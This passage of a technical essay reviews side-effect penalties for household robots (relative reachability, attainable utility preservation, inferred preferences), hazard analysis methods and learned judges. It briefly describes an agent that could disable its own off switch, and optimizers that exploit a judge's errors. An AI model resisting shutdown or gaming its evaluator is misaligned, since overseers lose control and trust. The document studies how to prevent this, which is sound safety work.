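S is the set of possible states, s is the current state and b is a baseline for comparison. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't.

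Suppose a room contains two glasses, each either intact or broken, which gives four states. While both are intact, the robot can reach all four. Breaking one glass puts two of the four out of reach, so d is 0.5. Breaking both leaves only one within reach, so d is 0.75. An older measure, which depends only on whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so after the first glass breaks, it gives the robot no reason to avoid breaking the second.

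Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares, and found that the choice of baseline mattered a great deal.

| Baseline | The robot compares the current state with | Unwanted behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The scene when it started | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| Inaction | The scene if it had never acted | It rescues a vase from the end of a belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back to break |
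| Stepwise inaction | The scene if it had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability scored at or near the maximum in all three of the paper's main tests. The scores are optimistic because the researchers chose β separately for each test, using a performance measure hidden from the robot. Someone deploying a robot in a home wouldn't have that measure.

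Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of extra goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward for that goal that the robot could still collect after taking action a in state s. The robot then receives

task reward − λ × (sum of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|) / (sum of Q_i(s, nothing))

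If three goals are worth 10, 6 and 4 after doing nothing and 9, 6 and 1 after some action, the fraction is (1 + 0 + 3)/20, or 0.2. With λ at its default of 0.67, the robot's penalty for the action is about 0.13.

AUP also penalizes gains in the robot's ability to achieve goals. Otherwise, a robot could disable its own off switch without penalty, because staying on improves its chances of achieving almost any goal. AUP behaved correctly in all five test gridworlds, compared with three for relative reachability and two for an ordinary learner. Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's better results to its stepwise baseline and its penalty on gains, and they expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same design choices. However, penalizing gains also discourages welcome improvements.

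The larger test used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow, move and die on a big grid. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game and called side effects a large, unsolved problem. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, measured how much an agent disturbed green patterns that its reward ignored. Their AUP agent used a single extra goal, which a network derived from random exploration. The table compares this agent with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and with a simple penalty for any change from the starting state.

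| Task | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty | Simple change penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns, easy | 27.8% | Also low, but less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells keep appearing | 39% | Usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |

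The simple penalty did well in tasks where only the agent changed its surroundings, but failed when other things changed too. A home with people in it is more like the third task, where AUP also earned 11% more reward than the agent without a penalty, but more than a third of the side effects remained. Raising λ far enough made the agent stop moving, which would pass as safe in an audit that ignored inaction.

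In the knife run, the simplest form of relative reachability gives no penalty for leaving the drawer open or standing in the doorway, because the robot can close the drawer and leave the doorway. Only the scratch is permanent. The open drawer would be penalized if the program also predicted that a child might reach in and get hurt, but the designer would have to think of that danger beforehand to include it.

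"Doing nothing" is also hard to define for an arm that is holding something. If it means cutting the power, a glass in the gripper falls and breaks in the baseline too, so the robot is not penalized for dropping it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case in which doing nothing crashes a car on a winding road, so there is no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Later work has refined the formulas. *Low impact agency* (2023) treats relative reachability and AUP as two cases of one general measure, and shows that a newer "future tasks" penalty is equivalent to relative reachability in worlds without randomness. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with any scoring function and adjusts λ during use, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Presumably someone still has to recognize those outcomes, so the guarantee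 wouldn't cover harms that nobody notices.

### Preferences inferred from a room

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the fact that people have already arranged a home to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken in a busy room, the people who live there have probably been walking around it. The method works as follows:

1. List the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases, and give each an unknown weight.
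2. For a given set of weights, consider everything a person with those preferences might have done in the room before the robot arrived.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room as the robot found it.
4. Choose the weights that make this total as large as possible.
5. Add the inferred preferences to the robot's instructions.

The researchers compared it with relative reachability and with a penalty on any change in the features.

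| Test | Inferred preferences | Relative reachability | Change penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase in the robot's path | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Toy train moving on a track | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Breaks it to keep it in place |
| Apple trees and a basket, no instructions | Picks apples | Picks none | Picks none |
| Train needs a battery, instructions don't mention it | Supplies one | Lets it stop | Lets it stop |
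| Vase far from the person's usual route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |

This is the only one of the three methods that allows welcome changes, such as supplying the battery. Krakovna and colleagues expected it to interfere with moving things because it relies on the starting state, but it didn't in the toy train test. It failed to protect the distant vase because the person never had a reason to go near it, so the vase's survival was no evidence that they cared about it. When the program didn't assume a known starting point for the person, it considered routes that would have taken them past the vase and avoided breaking it.

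For the knife run, a kitchen full of closed drawers is good evidence that people want drawers closed, since it is so easy to leave one open. A worktop that is still smooth after years of cooking is also evidence that people want it kept that way. But a home without children provides no evidence about the precautions needed when a child visits. The method also needs a model of how the room changes and a hand-written list of features. If nobody lists "worktop scratched", the program can't infer a preference about it, so the method can still miss harms that nobody thought to list.

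Damage signals, such as the force, heat and liquid readings of Balaji and colleagues, remove the need for a rule about each event. They could register the scratch if its force exceeded the worktop's threshold. They would not register an open drawer or a blocked doorway, because neither damages anything.

### Finding the missing rules

None of these remedies covers all three harms, so designers also need ways to extend the list. According to *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, industrial hazard analysis usually follows the ISO 12100 standard, whose procedures are generic, so researchers have adapted two more structured methods to robots.

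A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guidewords such as "no", "late" and "other than" to each step of the intended behavior. For "the robot closes the drawer", "no" means the drawer stays open, and "other than" might mean it closes on somebody's fingers. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines commands and feedback. For each command, analysts ask what happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or stops it too soon. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which combines two such techniques, notes that many older methods focus on failures of single components and are less suited to identifying unsafe interactions.

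Either method would probably find the open drawer. *Physical AI* lists what a hazard record contains: who or what could be harmed, the triggering conditions, the observable signals and the severity. From such a record, a designer could write

G(drawer open ∧ knife inside → F[0,30] drawer closed)

which gives the robot 30 seconds to close the drawer.

Structured methods can find hazards that brainstorming misses. In *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), an analyst found every hazard that an earlier expert workshop had listed for one robot, and some new ones. One new hazard was that the robot might get in the way of medical staff during an intervention, which is similar to blocking a doorway.

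Language models can speed up this work. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) reports that an AI-assisted analysis of driving found 20% more hazards than a manual one in up to 80% less time. This comparison doesn't show how many hazards both analyses missed. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), the thoroughness of STPA varied more than threefold across models from five vendors. One analysis in that paper derived a constraint from each of 156 possible unsafe commands, but the program had generated those 156 entries from its own list of controllers and commands, so the analysis omitted anything missing from that list.

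People can also review runs that passed every rule. A program could list every difference between the scene before and after each run, using the "change nothing else" clause to flag differences for review instead of failing the run. A reviewer who saw "drawer open" at the end of 40 runs would soon ask for a rule about it. Reviewers would find frequent harms quickly, but rare ones could take hundreds of reviews to find, and the comparison might miss scratches entirely.

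Past accidents can suggest further rules. *RECALL-MM* (2025), a dataset of consumer product recalls, is based partly on the idea that past incidents can extend a risk analysis. For example, a recall of a cabinet that tips over would suggest a rule against pulling on tall furniture. Such records are especially useful for household robots because designers can learn from accidents that have already happened to people. They won't cover things that only a robot would do, such as standing motionless in a doorway with a knife.

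### How many hazards a list misses

I know of no published measurement of the harms that a household robot's rules miss, but researchers have tested the methods that produce such lists of rules. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA on safety-critical software with two older techniques, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works forward from component failures, and fault tree analysis, which works backward from accidents. Recall is the share of the expected findings that an analysis contained.

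| Technique | Mean recall | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 88 minutes |

Even the best technique missed more than half of the hazards on the reference list. Analysts with weeks instead of two hours would presumably do better. But recall is measured against that list, so hazards that both the analysts and the list omit don't count as misses.

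Real accidents provide a more independent test. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy checked four methods, including HAZOP, against 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. Robot researchers could similarly write their rules first, then collect incidents from homes and count how many the rules would have flagged.

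Without incident data, two teams could analyze the same robot separately to estimate how many hazards remain unidentified. If one team finds 20 hazards and the other finds 25, with 10 in common, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 25 / 10 = 50. Together they have found 35, so about 15 are still missing. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

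Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and say that HAZOP and FMEA don't guarantee completeness. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, sets a more achievable goal, that analysts know which types of hazard they haven't investigated. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) names five kinds of change that protection should survive, which could serve as a checklist: changes in the surroundings, the robot's state and history, its commands, its components and the physics. The knife clauses deal mostly with the surroundings, and a designer could state that limit.

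### A partial list or a learned judge

One way to address these gaps is to train a model to recognize harm and have it judge each run. Such a model might flag the open drawer even though no rule lists it. Peng and colleagues deliberately avoided learned judges so that anyone can reproduce their verdicts from the trace alone. An engineer who disagrees with a verdict can find and dispute the rule behind it.

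Omissions are also easier to find in a written list. Anyone can read the knife rules and check whether they mention drawers. A learned judge has to be tested on open drawers, and one that flags an open drawer in a bright kitchen may still miss one in a dark kitchen. The language-model judge in Zhan and colleagues' tests was wrong about most unsafe runs. A failure search would make this problem worse, because an optimizer that lowers a learned score can find the judge's mistakes instead of the robot's.

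However, readers notice that a specification has no rule about open drawers only if they think of drawers, and they often overlook the same harms as the people who wrote it. A learned judge is therefore most useful for suggesting which passing runs a person should watch. If it flags an open drawer and the person agrees, an engineer can write the rule and rescore every stored trace that recorded the drawer's position.
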